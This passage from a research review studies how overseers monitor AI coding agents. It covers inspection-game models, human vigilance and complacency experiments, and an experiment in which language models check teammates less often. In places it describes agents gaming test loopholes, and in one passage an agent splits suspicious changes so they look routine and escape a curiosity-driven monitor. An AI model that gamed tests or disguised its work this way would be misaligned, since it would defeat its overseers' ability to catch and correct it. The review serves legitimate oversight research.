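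In the model, the world is in either a high-risk or a low-risk state, and the overseer cannot see which. For the software firm, the high-risk state could be a loophole in its automated tests that lets coding agents pass without doing the job. The loophole opens and closes at random. Agents get chances to exploit it only while it is open, and each chance goes to a different agent from a large population. Because an agent does not expect another chance, it considers only how closely the firm is monitoring at that moment.

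The paper's worked example sets the rate of chances at λ = 4, the cost of monitoring at c = 1.5, the discount rate at r = 2 and both rates of switching between states at 1. If the unit of time is a month, the loophole stays open for an average of one month, then closed for an average of one month. While it is open, agents get four chances a month. Monitoring everything costs the firm 1.5 a month, and monitoring half the work costs half as much. The firm loses 1 for each violation it misses. The discounting is steep, so a loss one month away counts for about 14 percent of a loss today, and a steady loss of 1.5 a month forever adds up to only 0.75.

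The firm keeps an estimate, p, of the probability that the loophole is open. If it catches a violation, p jumps to 100 percent, because violations are possible only in the high-risk state. If it looks and finds nothing, p falls. If it doesn't look, p drifts toward 50 percent, the long-run average. Between catches, p changes at the rate

1 − 2p − 4xy · p(1 − p)

where x is the share of chances that agents take and y is the share of work that the firm monitors. The first part, 1 − 2p, comes from the loophole opening and closing by itself, and the last part is what the firm learns. The last part is zero if y is zero, so a firm that doesn't look learns nothing. It is also zero if x is zero, so a firm whose agents never violate learns nothing either.

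### Why acting on the data can gain nothing

Suppose for now that agents commit a violation whenever they can. A firm with a *static* policy ignores its findings and always assumes a 50 percent chance that the loophole is open. It expects two violations a month, which would cost more than monitoring, so it monitors everything forever. Its total discounted loss is 0.75.

A firm with a *myopic* policy updates its estimate, p, but monitors only when the immediate expected benefit, 4p, exceeds the cost of 1.5, which happens when p is above 37.5 percent. After a catch, the firm monitors everything. If it finds nothing more, its estimate falls to 37.5 percent in about 17 days, according to the equation above. Stopping entirely would let the estimate rise again, so the firm then monitors about 27 percent of the work, which holds the estimate at 37.5 percent until the next catch.

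Che and colleagues prove that the myopic firm loses as much in the long run as the static firm, even though it uses data that the static firm ignores. When its estimate is above 37.5 percent, the myopic firm pays 1.5 a month to monitor everything. At 37.5 percent, expected violations in the work it leaves unmonitored cost as much as monitoring that work would, so it still loses 1.5 a month. Skipping would save money only at a lower estimate, which the firm never reaches because it cuts back its monitoring too soon.

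This result assumes that the firm finds violations only by monitoring. If whistleblowers or victims report enough violations, the firm's estimate can fall below 37.5 percent even while it isn't monitoring, and the myopic policy then beats the static one.

### Why the best policy keeps looking

The *optimal* policy also takes into account what the firm will learn from monitoring. Suppose, using an invented cutoff, that the firm monitors everything until its estimate falls to 30 percent, which takes about 21 days after a catch instead of 17. To hold its estimate there, it has to monitor about 48 percent of the work. It then loses 0.71 a month on monitoring and 0.63 on missed violations, or 1.34 in total. The myopic firm always loses 1.5 a month, so this firm loses less when its estimate is at 30 percent and the same amount when its estimate is higher.

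The extra days of monitoring cost more than the violations they prevent would have. In return, the firm becomes confident enough to come out ahead by skipping later looks. A lower cutoff saves more on each skipped look, but the firm takes longer to reach it and can then skip fewer looks. However long the firm searches without finding anything, its estimate of the chance that the loophole is open can't fall below about 19 percent, because the loophole may have just opened. Che and colleagues prove that the best cutoff in cases like this lies between that floor and the myopic cutoff.

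A firm that uses the best cutoff keeps monitoring part of the work indefinitely, because the loophole can open at any time and only monitoring would reveal it. In older models of this kind, the hidden state never changes, so the overseer stops monitoring for good after a long enough clean record.

The optimal policy keeps monitoring only if violations would otherwise be frequent enough. At a monitoring cost of 1.5, the static and myopic firms stop monitoring if agents would commit fewer than three violations a month while the loophole is open. The optimal firm continues at somewhat lower rates, but Che and colleagues prove that it too stops in the long run below some rate between 1.5 and 3. The wish to learn would therefore not be enough reason to keep monitoring an AI system that rarely misbehaves even when it can, unless monitoring cost very little or a violation were very harmful.

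### How the wish to learn deters violations

Now suppose that agents respond to monitoring. In the worked example, the deterrence threshold is 0.3, so an agent exploits the loophole if it expects the firm to monitor less than 30 percent of the work. Agents cannot see the firm's findings, so they base this expectation on the firm's average monitoring rate while the loophole is open.

The static firm again plays the ordinary inspection game. It monitors 30 percent of the work, agents take 75 percent of their chances to violate (0.5 × 4 × 0.75 = 1.5), and its loss is still 0.75. The myopic firm also loses 0.75, but its agents take more than 75 percent of their chances. It monitors less when the loophole is closed, and the additional violations cost exactly as much as it saves on monitoring.

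Suppose the myopic firm starts to value what it learns. At the same violation rate, it now keeps monitoring at estimates where it used to cut back. Agents then face more than 30 percent monitoring and start to comply. As violations become rarer, monitoring becomes less worthwhile, and the firm cuts back until agents again face 30 percent. They end up monitored as much as before but violate less, just as they did with a moderately curious overseer. Che and colleagues call this informational motive an "endogenous commitment device", meaning that it arises from the overseer's own interests and doesn't need a contract.

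| Policy | Share of chances agents take | Total discounted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 75% | 0.75 |
| Myopic | More than 75% | 0.75 |
| Optimal | Less than under the myopic policy, but more than 37.5% | Between 0.375 and 0.75 |
| Full commitment | None | About 0.225 |

A firm that could commit would always monitor just over 30 percent of the work, at a cost of about 0.45 a month. The paper's theorems give lower limits on the losses under the optimal policy. Agents must commit violations at more than 37.5 percent of their opportunities (1.5/4), because at lower rates even a firm following that policy would stop monitoring. While the loophole is open, the firm then loses at least 0.525 a month to missed violations and 0.225 to monitoring, for a discounted loss of at least 0.375. The informational motive therefore provides at most about 70 percent of the benefit of commitment in this example.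 It cannot provide the full benefit because the firm learns only by catching violations.

The motive to learn also makes penalties effective again. If the penalty doubles, the deterrence threshold falls to 15 percent. The static and myopic firms respond by monitoring less, and violations stay where they were, as Tsebelis argued. Under the optimal policy, a heavier penalty reduces violations, because if they stayed at the old rate, the firm's wish to learn would lead it to monitor above the new threshold.

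A firm with several groups of agents and limited reviewing time also has to decide which group to monitor first. Che and colleagues suggest ranking the groups by the highest monitoring cost at which checking them would still be worthwhile, counting what the firm would learn. Two groups that are equally likely to be in the high-risk state can rank differently, for example if the risk lasts longer in one of them. A group tends to move down the ranking while the firm monitors it and finds nothing, and neglected groups may move up, so a good record doesn't permanently exclude a group from monitoring. This method is not always optimal, but under certain conditions it is close to optimal when there are many groups.

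### When agents see the same data

All of this deterrence depends on the firm knowing something that the agents do not. If agents see the same record of catches, they can work out the firm's estimate and adjust to it. Right after a catch, they take 37.5 percent of their chances. When the estimate has fallen to 50 percent they take 75 percent, and at 37.5 percent they take them all. At each of these points a look is worth exactly what it costs, so the firm gains nothing by learning. Che and colleagues prove that the static, myopic and optimal policies then all lead to the same loss, which is 0.75 in the example. (For the optimal policy, the proof covers equilibria in which monitoring changes abruptly at no more than a finite number of estimates.)

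This conflicts with some of the ways to make a promise credible. A regulator with a reputation for vigilance needs agents to see that it inspects, and a firm that lets outsiders verify its random reviews has to publish them. Publishing the findings would also show agents how worried the firm is. The firm could publish only the dates of its reviews, but a sudden increase in reviews would probably reveal that it had found something.

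Many AI agents may be like the agents who see the data. Copies of one AI model could share notes about which shortcuts got caught, and a developer usually hears when a customer catches its system misbehaving. A single agent that does all of a firm's coding and remembers its work knows when it has been caught. It would also have to consider how getting caught today affects monitoring tomorrow, which no agent in the theoretical model does. The result fits best where many separate agents, or many runs of one agent without shared memory, each get an occasional chance to misbehave.

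### A taste for knowing and a use for knowledge

Monitoring to learn is an investment in later decisions. Suppose a review costs $100 and has a one-in-ten chance of exposing a new trick for passing the tests. If knowing about the trick would save the firm $3,000 over the following months, the information from the review is worth $300 on average. In the last month before the firm retires the product, that information is worth nothing because the firm has no later decision to improve, though an engineer might still want to read the code out of curiosity.

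An overseer with only an informational motive has no reason to monitor once violations stop altogether, so monitoring continues only if some violations remain. An overseer who is curious enough can keep monitoring even when the agent fully complies. But curiosity is not aimed at preventing harm, whereas the informational motive directs monitoring to where a discovery would change what the overseer does.

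Economists sometimes leave open why an overseer values information. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a regulator that can learn a firm's quality by paying for inspections. Inspections give the firm a reason to maintain quality because the results affect its reputation, but the regulator also values the information directly, either out of curiosity or because other people use the results, such as patients choosing a hospital. For deterrence, the source of that value matters only if the value would disappear once quality was reliably good, as it might if patients then stopped reading the reports.

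### How curiosity can fail

An overseer's interest may fade. Suppose v starts at 1.5 and halves with every hundred clean reviews. After about 60 clean reviews, v falls below the cost of looking, and the agent can start to violate occasionally. After 200, the violation rate is above 6 percent. Catching a violation may then revive the overseer's interest, which would bring back a slower version of the loop of trust and neglect.

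The closest evidence for such fading concerns attention, not curiosity. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They point to fatigue from tedious checks, complacency, and overload from the volume and complexity of agents' output. If they are right, tired overseers will look less often and detect fewer violations when they do look. One of their remedies is to limit what an agent may do without approval, so that people are asked to look only when a decision needs human judgement. This might also keep reviewers interested for longer, since they would see fewer routine cases.

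Curiosity can also draw attention to what is new and away from what is dangerous. Suppose a reviewer has time for 100 reviews a month and can choose from 100 new features, which interest her (v = 1.5), and 100 routine updates, which don't (v = 0). The other numbers are the same as in the inspection game. If neither kind interested her, she would read 25 of each, and agents would violate in 10 percent of each. Because she is curious, she reads 75 new features and 25 routine updates, and agents stop violating in the new features. But reading a routine update now leaves her time for one fewer new feature, so she is willing to read one only if the violation rate among routine updates reaches 15 percent.

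The firm is slightly worse off than with the uninterested reviewer. Missed violations cost it 112.5 a month instead of 150, but reviewing costs it 100 instead of 50. The result is much worse if the reviewer thinks dull changes are also harmless. If she puts the loss from a bad routine update at 1 when it is really 10, she never reads routine updates, agents violate in all hundred of them, and the firm loses 1,000. Reading 50 changes of each kind at random would have taken the same number of hours and deterred every violation.

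An agent may also be able to make itself uninteresting, for example by splitting one suspicious change into ten that look routine. It would gain nothing from this in the equilibrium of the inspection game, because its average payoff is zero whether or not the overseer is curious. An overseer who lost interest would soon expect more violations and start monitoring to catch them. But an overseer who monitors only when something seems surprising would not respond this way, so the agent could keep committing violations that look unsurprising. An AI system could learn to do this in training without planning it, as it can learn any violation that graders miss.

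The informational motive offers some protection against lasting lapses in monitoring. In the model by Che and colleagues, an overseer that stops looking at an apparently safe agent gradually becomes less sure that the agent is still safe, which gives the overseer a reason to look again. Curiosity would have the same advantage if it depended on how long ago the overseer last looked as well as on what the overseer saw.

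An overseer who learns most from violations may also come to want them. A researcher studying how agents cheat might leave a loophole open to see how the agents use it. That can be sensible in a test environment, but in a real product the firm would bear the losses from any cheating the researcher allowed.

### Little work on AI overseers

Few published models apply either motive to the oversight of AI systems. The game between a solver and an auditor by Agarwal and colleagues is the closest to the calculation with v. If their auditor gains 10 for catching a violation, loses 1 for each audit and loses nothing from false alarms, a bonus of 0.4 for every audit would lower the violation rate from 10 to 6 percent, as curiosity did above.

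The auditor will always audit a solver that always behaves only if auditing a good answer leaves the auditor no worse off on balance, counting false alarms. Designers could set the auditor's rewards to make this true, but Agarwal and colleagues note that constant auditing may still be undesirable when audits are expensive. They instead propose changing both systems' rewards during training to keep the solver honest with little auditing.

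Tong does include a human overseer who learns, but she learns from what happens when she lets the AI act. In the warehouse example, each dangerous move that goes ahead has a 90 percent chance of toppling a stack or dropping an item. The operator learns from either accident that the robot's proposals are hazardous, so she usually finds out after one dangerous move. If she stops a move, she doesn't see how it would have turned out, so wanting to learn gives her a reason to leave the robot alone. In Che and colleagues' model, by contrast, the overseer learns only by looking. Tong leaves open how best to combine learning from outcomes with signals from the AI over many rounds.

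Work on AI evaluation tends to focus on supports other than curiosity. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool* argues that evaluating AI systems is much less useful alone than combined with other tools. It lists commitments, repeated interaction, reputation tracking, penalties and subsidies, but not the evaluator's desire to learn.

Relying on curiosity to sustain oversight by machines would also require machines that are curious or can be trained to be. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) tests for a related trait in language-model agents by putting the complete solution to a task where they can find it, for example in an executable file. It measures discovering the solution separately from acting on it, and concludes that language models lack this kind of curiosity. The agents were solving tasks, not checking anyone's work, but an AI reviewer with the same lack of curiosity could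 come across an odd file in a pull request and not open it.

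## Experiments with human overseers

An overseer can fail to check, or can check and miss the problem. The theory so far has mostly been about the first failure, because it deals with when a check is worth making. Economists have tested that choice in laboratory inspection games. Psychologists have mostly studied the second failure, using people who watch a screen for rare events. The two failures need different remedies, because a bonus or an interest in the work gives a reviewer a reason to check but may not help them find the problem.

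### Inspection games in the laboratory

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people at the University of Leipzig play an inspection game for 30 rounds. Participants first earned money in a quiz, so that a thief would be taking something its owner had worked for. Half then became citizens and half inspectors. In each round, a computer randomly grouped two citizens with two inspectors. Each citizen could steal from the other, in which case the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to learn whether one of the citizens had stolen, and got 10 points for catching a thief. A caught thief paid a penalty of 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half.

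In the mixed equilibrium, citizens steal half the time under either penalty. Inspectors inspect 83 percent of the time when the penalty is low (5/6) and 20 percent when it is high (5/25). In the laboratory, the higher penalty reduced inspection, as Tsebelis argued, but by less than the equilibrium predicts. Contrary to the prediction, it also reduced theft. The odds that a given citizen stole fell by about two thirds, and the penalty affected theft more strongly than inspection.

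Under the high penalty, the inspectors inspected too often. Fewer than half of the citizens stole, so the average inspection lost the inspectors money, but they still inspected more than 20 percent of the time. Under the low penalty, they inspected too rarely. More than half of the citizens stole, so the average inspection made a profit, but they inspected less than 83 percent of the time.

Rauhut and Junker attribute this to limits on people's rationality, and simulated players who misjudge their surroundings or choose partly at random. To see why randomness would make penalties work, suppose everyone decides by coin toss half of the time and otherwise does whatever benefits them most. The inspection rate then stays between 25 and 75 percent.

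| Penalty | Inspection rate that deters theft | Actual inspection rate | Theft rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 75% | 75% |
| 25 | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Under the high penalty, the inspectors' coin tosses alone produce enough inspection to make stealing unprofitable on average, so the only thefts left are those that citizens decide by coin toss. Under the low penalty, inspectors can't inspect often enough to deter anyone. The high penalty works because inspectors keep inspecting even when it is no longer profitable for them. If this is what happened in Leipzig, inspectors who calculated more carefully would have deterred less theft.

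The evidence on penalties is mixed. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) introduced an experiment to test the same prediction, and he later described it as confirming that heavier penalties lead to fewer inspections but not fewer crimes. In both sets of results, people inspect less when penalties rise. Agarwal and colleagues expect the same of an AI auditor.

A later experiment with 200 people, reported in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015), used a similar game but changed the inspectors' payoffs instead, giving them a stronger incentive to inspect. In theory, this should reduce crime and leave the inspection rate unchanged. Crime did fall, but inspectors also inspected more. In the earlier calculations, the overseer inspected 25 percent of cases whether a check cost 1 or 0.1, and even when the overseer was moderately curious and enjoyed checking.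 Real people would probably check more often if checking cost less or was more enjoyable.

Inspecting is very easy in these games. It takes one click and always reveals the truth, and inspectors learn after each round what they missed. An engineer reviewing an agent's code may need an hour and may never hear about a fault they missed. Theft was also common in the laboratory, whereas a firm may see one bad change in a hundred. The experiments are therefore evidence of how willing people are to inspect, but they don't show how well people would detect problems.

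### Checks that quietly stop

How agents react when an overseer stops monitoring them depends on what the agents expected. *Breaking bad* (Hakimov and Kajackaite, 2022) describes a large online experiment in which people were asked to report something truthfully over several rounds, when they could gain by lying. The researchers could see who lied. Few people did, whether the researchers checked the reports or asked for honesty and promised not to check.

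In the main version, participants did not know whether their group would be checked. Those who went several rounds without a check began to cheat significantly more often. Participants who knew from the start that nobody would check them showed no such increase, so the missing checks must have changed how people saw the rule. They may have concluded that nobody took it seriously.

A firm that announces reviews and lets them lapse might therefore get worse behaviour than a firm that openly trusts its agents. But this happens only if the agents were somewhat honest to begin with and notice the lapse. An AI model with fixed parameters and no memory of earlier tasks would not detect it.

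### Paying for information that changes nothing

The calculation with v, the intrinsic value of a look, assumed that an overseer can gain from looking even when it prevents no violation. People do pay for information they can't use. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2016), Bennett, Bode and colleagues offered 80 participants the chance to learn the result of a lottery early. Participants gave up considerable amounts of money to do so, even though knowing early could not change the result. The researchers explained this choice with a model in which people dislike remaining uncertain.

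People will also accept pain to satisfy their curiosity. For *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Hsee and Ruan left students waiting in a room with ten pens, some of which gave an electric shock when clicked. Students who could tell from the labels which pens would shock them clicked about three on average, while those who couldn't tell clicked about five.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2009) found in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* that people were most curious about trivia questions when they were moderately confident of the answer, and less curious when they had no idea or were almost certain. Participants also spent scarce tokens and waiting time on the answers they were most curious about.

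In *Valuation of Knowledge and Ignorance in Mesolimbic Reward Circuitry* (2018), Charpentier, Bromberg-Martin and Sharot found that people wanted advance knowledge more when they expected to win money than when they expected to lose it. They would even pay to stay ignorant of a likely loss. A company that suspects its AI product has a serious fault could be similarly reluctant to audit it, in addition to any reluctance over the cost.

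No participant in these experiments received the same answer hundreds of times, so the experiments do not show how long interest lasts when the answer never changes. But if curiosity comes from uncertainty, it should weaken as reviews keep finding no faults. Uncertainty can be measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. A review with a 10 percent chance of finding a fault has 0.47 bits, and one with a 1 percent chance has 0.08. If interest were proportional to uncertainty, it would fall by more than 80 percent between the two.

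An overseer who is curious only about whether there was a violation would therefore lose interest in an agent that never commits one. As in the calculation with v, curiosity can sustain full inspection only if clean work is interesting too. The experiments also involved only seconds or minutes of effort, so they are weak evidence that the same curiosity would get someone through an hour of reading code.

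### Watching for rare events

Overseers may notice less over time, even if they keep watching. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. He published the results in 1948 in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and were asked to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. Their detection rate fell by about 10 to 15 percentage points after the first half hour and more slowly after that.

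Rarity makes detection harder even for someone who is fresh. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They changed only how often a tool was present:

| Images that contained a tool | Tools that people missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

After many images without a tool, people gave up sooner on each new image. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) reported a larger set of experiments and found that people could still tell tools from other objects just as well when tools were rare, but wanted more evidence before reporting one.

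Other researchers disputed how much of this is a failure to see. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that people get into the habit of pressing "no" and press it before they can stop themselves. When participants could take back their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. But many misses remained when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe used harder images in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (2009).

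Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms that showed cancer, and 50 that did not, to the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic. Cancer was rare there, and the additions hardly changed how often radiologists saw it. They missed 30 percent of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

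If reviewing code works the same way, good behaviour weakens oversight even when the overseer carries out every inspection it promised. The agent in the inspection game has a benefit of 2 and a penalty of 8. If reviewers catch 93 percent of violations in the cases they inspect, they have to inspect about 27 percent of cases to deter it. Once violations are so rare that reviewers catch only 70 percent, they have to inspect about 36 percent. An overseer who committed to inspecting 30 percent would therefore deter the agent at first, but not later. These detection rates are only an illustration, because looking for a tool in an image takes far less reasoning than reading a pull request.

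### Trusting a machine that works

Psychologists call it automation complacency when people monitor a machine less closely because it usually works. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the classic experiment. Participants in a simple flight simulator kept the aircraft on course and managed its fuel, while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. They also had to notice when the system failed to deal with one.

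Participants whose system stayed equally reliable throughout caught about 33 percent of its failures, while those whose system switched between being more and less reliable caught about 82 percent. Constant reliability made people worse at noticing failures, whether the system was good or mediocre. When watching the system was their only job, participants caught nearly all of its failures.

This kind of complacency falls between the two ways of failing. Participants gave their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it, without deciding to skip any checks. A developer who answers messages while a coding agent runs is in much the same position. An incentive could help by making the developer look at the agent's work more often, though this would leave somewhat less time for messages.

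People may monitor an automated system better after doing its task themselves for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, gave some participants manual control of the automated task for a short period in the middle of the session. When the automation took over again, they noticed more of its failures than people who had only watched.

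### Whether planted test cases help

If people miss targets because the targets are rare, an overseer can make them more common by adding test targets. Airport security uses software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, a practice called threat image projection. The screener has to flag the weapon and then learns that it was a test. This measures how well screeners perform and might also keep them alert.

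The 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues support the second use, under certain conditions. The experimenters reduced misses by interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right. People then stayed ready to report targets when the rare-target search resumed without feedback. Several other attempts to reduce misses failed.

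In *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012), Schwark, Sandry and colleagues falsely told participants that they had missed targets. Participants then found more of the real targets, but also raised more false alarms. Any method that works by making people readier to report something will probably also increase false alarms.

A firm that planted errors in 5 percent of an AI system's answers would raise the share of faulty answers from, say, 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. In the experiment where people searched images for tools, they missed 30 percent of targets when one image in a hundred had a target and 16 percent when one in ten did. Planting errors at the 5 percent rate would therefore probably help, but reviewers would still miss a larger share of errors than if half of the answers were wrong.

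A bonus for finding planted errors also pays reviewers to look, which might be useful even if detection stayed the same. Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers also treat missed test errors as evidence that a reviewer's judgement is slipping, and respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that records of these misses could turn into workplace surveillance or a target that people learn to game.

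### People reviewing the work of AI systems

Studies of AI review have used planted errors mainly to measure how often reviewers catch them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted factual errors and about the same share of important omissions. These rates alone don't show whether the physicians read the drafts carefully and missed the errors or barely read them.

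Dissanayake and colleagues studied 36 people working with a coding agent, giving each participant six short programming tasks in Python. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made a mistake that the automatic checks caught and explained in another two, and made a mistake that passed the checks in the remaining two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent, and the researchers recorded these actions.

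In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the code ignored refunds. Running the provided example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Of the 71 silent mistakes with usable results, participants fixed 28, or 39 percent. The records show what happened with the other 43:

| What the participant did | Silent mistakes missed or left unfixed |
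|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the mistake but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the mistake but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Only the first row clearly shows participants not looking. In the other 37 cases, participants did more than the task required, so a firm that counted reviews would have found very little wrong. In 79 percent of the failures with a valid rating, participants rated their confidence in the final code 4 or 5 out of 5.

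Motivation probably still played some part. Rerunning an example takes less effort than inventing a test, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to need as much care. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But this comparison may overstate how much patience helped, because participants who found a mistake then spent time fixing it.

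Skill seems to matter at least as much. The six beginners fixed about 17 percent of the silent mistakes, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 percent, and the seven advanced programmers 57 percent. These groups are small, but the pattern makes sense, since a beginner may not know which test would reveal a problem, and a larger bonus would not quickly change that. The mistakes also varied widely in difficulty. Participants fixed 75 percent of those in the billing task but only 8 percent in another task.

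Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent mistakes in the first half of the session and 51 percent in the second, after the researchers had shown them their first-half results. They were about equally likely to make an extra check in both halves (91 percent in one, 92 in the other), but in the second they better understood what their checks revealed. Their confidence barely changed. The improvement is encouraging for the use of planted errors with feedback, though some of it may have come from practice.

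The effect of seeing the agent fail may wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues consider this only suggestive, because the second figure comes from just six people. If it holds up, one correct task is enough to restore people's trust, and test errors would have to be frequent.

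Faults were common in all of these participants' tasks. The agent made a mistake in two thirds of the tasks, and a silent mistake in one third. The experiments on rare targets suggest that reviewers would do worse at a firm whose agent makes one silent mistake in a hundred changes.

People sometimes notice a problem but seem to do nothing about it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in its ratings and asked experts how much they agreed with each one. Agreement averaged 2.73 for the ratings with planted errors and 3.85 for the correct ratings, and the experts noticed large errors more often than small ones. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21 percent of cases with a planted error, compared with 17 percent of cases where the AI was right.

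*EduPanel* treats this as a gap between detecting an error and acting on it. A more charitable reading is that an expert who has already rated a video correctly should not change that rating just because an AI system rates the video incorrectly. A better measure of acting on the error would be whether the experts stopped the incorrect rating from reaching the teacher.

People can improve an AI agent's work even if they miss many of its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reviews studies of three systems that let a person step in while an agent works in a browser or on a research task, and reports that these systems performed better than fully autonomous ones. People using these systems can also steer the agent and supply information it lacks, so the better performance does not show that people are good at finding the agent's hidden mistakes.

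### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer," which goes further than saying that people miss things. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. The evidence is much better for some parts of the argument than for others.

People lose skills they no longer practise. The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. They counted only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

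The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain part of it. The doctors were also still looking for growths themselves, with AI as an aid. Overseeing an agent that does the whole job might erode skill faster, because the overseer practises even less, or it might exercise a different skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those who used a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than those who wrote unaided. The study examined writing with help, and does not show that the same people would be worse at catching an AI system's errors.

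People may also lose track of what an automated system is doing and struggle to take over when it fails. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports that, in a simulated navigation task, people who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide once it broke down. This is evidence that people lose awareness during a session, which is different from a lasting loss of ability.

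For coding agents, the paper relies on interviews and personal accounts, including blog posts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. According to Mitchell and colleagues, some of them took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. But Dhanorkar and Passi also found that developers set limits on an agent beforehand, planned the work with it and watched it as it ran. A developer who reads less of the finished code may have moved some of the effort to an earlier stage.

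The most worrying part of the argument is a feedback loop, which is also the part with the least data. If developers train a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Those would make the next reviewers less careful, and their approvals would reinforce the pattern. Each step is plausible, and the paper cites evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, but it doesn't cite a study that observed the whole loop.

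Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to follow and authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the agents change.

The coding experiment offers some counterevidence. Participants got better at catching silent mistakes over the session, and those who said they often used AI agents did no worse than those who rarely did. Neither result refutes the paper, because a session with feedback is very different from months of approving clean work, and people who choose to use agents a lot may have started out as better programmers. A proper test would measure how many planted errors the same reviewers catch before and after several months of overseeing agents, and compare them with colleagues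 who spent those months writing the code themselves.

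## Experiments with AI overseers

A language model that reviews code all day doesn't tire as a person does. It may still check less after a run of clean results, because a model with a memory can use a good record as a reason to skip the next check. One recent experiment let already trained models choose between spending resources on a check and trusting a teammate. Another trained a model to check a second model's work.

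### A game in which every check costs a coin

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, had language models play an escape-room game in teams of four. The team escapes when an agent enters the right four-part password, and each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle. Each agent sees only its own puzzle. It can see which agents have endorsed an answer to each of the other three puzzles, but not the answer itself.

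In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently, or volunteer to enter the password. The right password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the agent that entered it. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. An agent that escapes scores the number of coins it has left.

Three of the four agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that let Chen choose the games in which its answer would be wrong. The agents played a series of games and carried a running summary from one to the next. Each model also played without the summary, as if every game were its first. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the team's record from the model's ordinary caution.

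| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory and a reliable D | Change | With memory, after D failed in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | −73% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | −58% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | −85% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | −76% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | −41% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | −8% | 5.2 |

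The counts are for the three agents together. The four most capable models checked far less once they could remember a reliable team, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini is a borderline case. Chen describes its drop as statistically significant in the main text but not in the appendix.

The models' checking depended on D's record, so they were not simply saving coins. But the drop in checking measures trust in the whole team more than trust in D. Even without memory, GPT-5.1 aimed only 7 percent of its checks at D, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 3 percent. Nearly all the checks that these two models dropped had been on teammates running the same model.

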